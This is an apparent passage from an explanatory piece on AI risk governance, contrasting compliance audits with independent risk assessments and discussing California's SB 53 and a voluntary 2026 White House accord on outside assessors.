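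A compliance audit can't establish that a risk rating is correct. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to run a certain hacking test and rate the risk "low" if the model scores below 50 percent. The developer runs the test, the model scores 40 percent, and the developer publishes a "low" rating. An auditor will correctly find that the developer followed its framework, but the rating may still be badly wrong if the model would have scored 70 percent with better tools. A rating can also be right even though the developer broke its framework, for example by skipping a required test on a model that is harmless.

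| Type of check | Question | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the developer do what the law and its own framework require? | Records of tests, decisions and safeguards |
| Review of the argument | Does the evidence support the rating? | The full argument and the evidence behind it |
| Independent risk assessment | How large is the risk? | The model, internal systems, staff and freedom to look for new dangers |

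Compliance audits are still useful. An audit might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters months earlier, and regular audits make it harder for a company to quietly drop a costly safeguard. But if a law only requires developers to follow their own frameworks, they have an incentive to write frameworks that are easy to follow.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but over-optimistic rating would probably fall within that exception. The law also protects certain employees who tell the authorities, or responsible people inside the company, about a serious danger. This protection doesn't cover reports to a non-profit assessor such as METR, so an employee who gave METR information without permission would need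 some other legal protection.

At the federal level, the leading American developers have so far made only a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies made it in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which nobody can enforce in court. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of fulfilling it. But a developer could replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one without breaking the accord, as long as the new assessor counted as independent.
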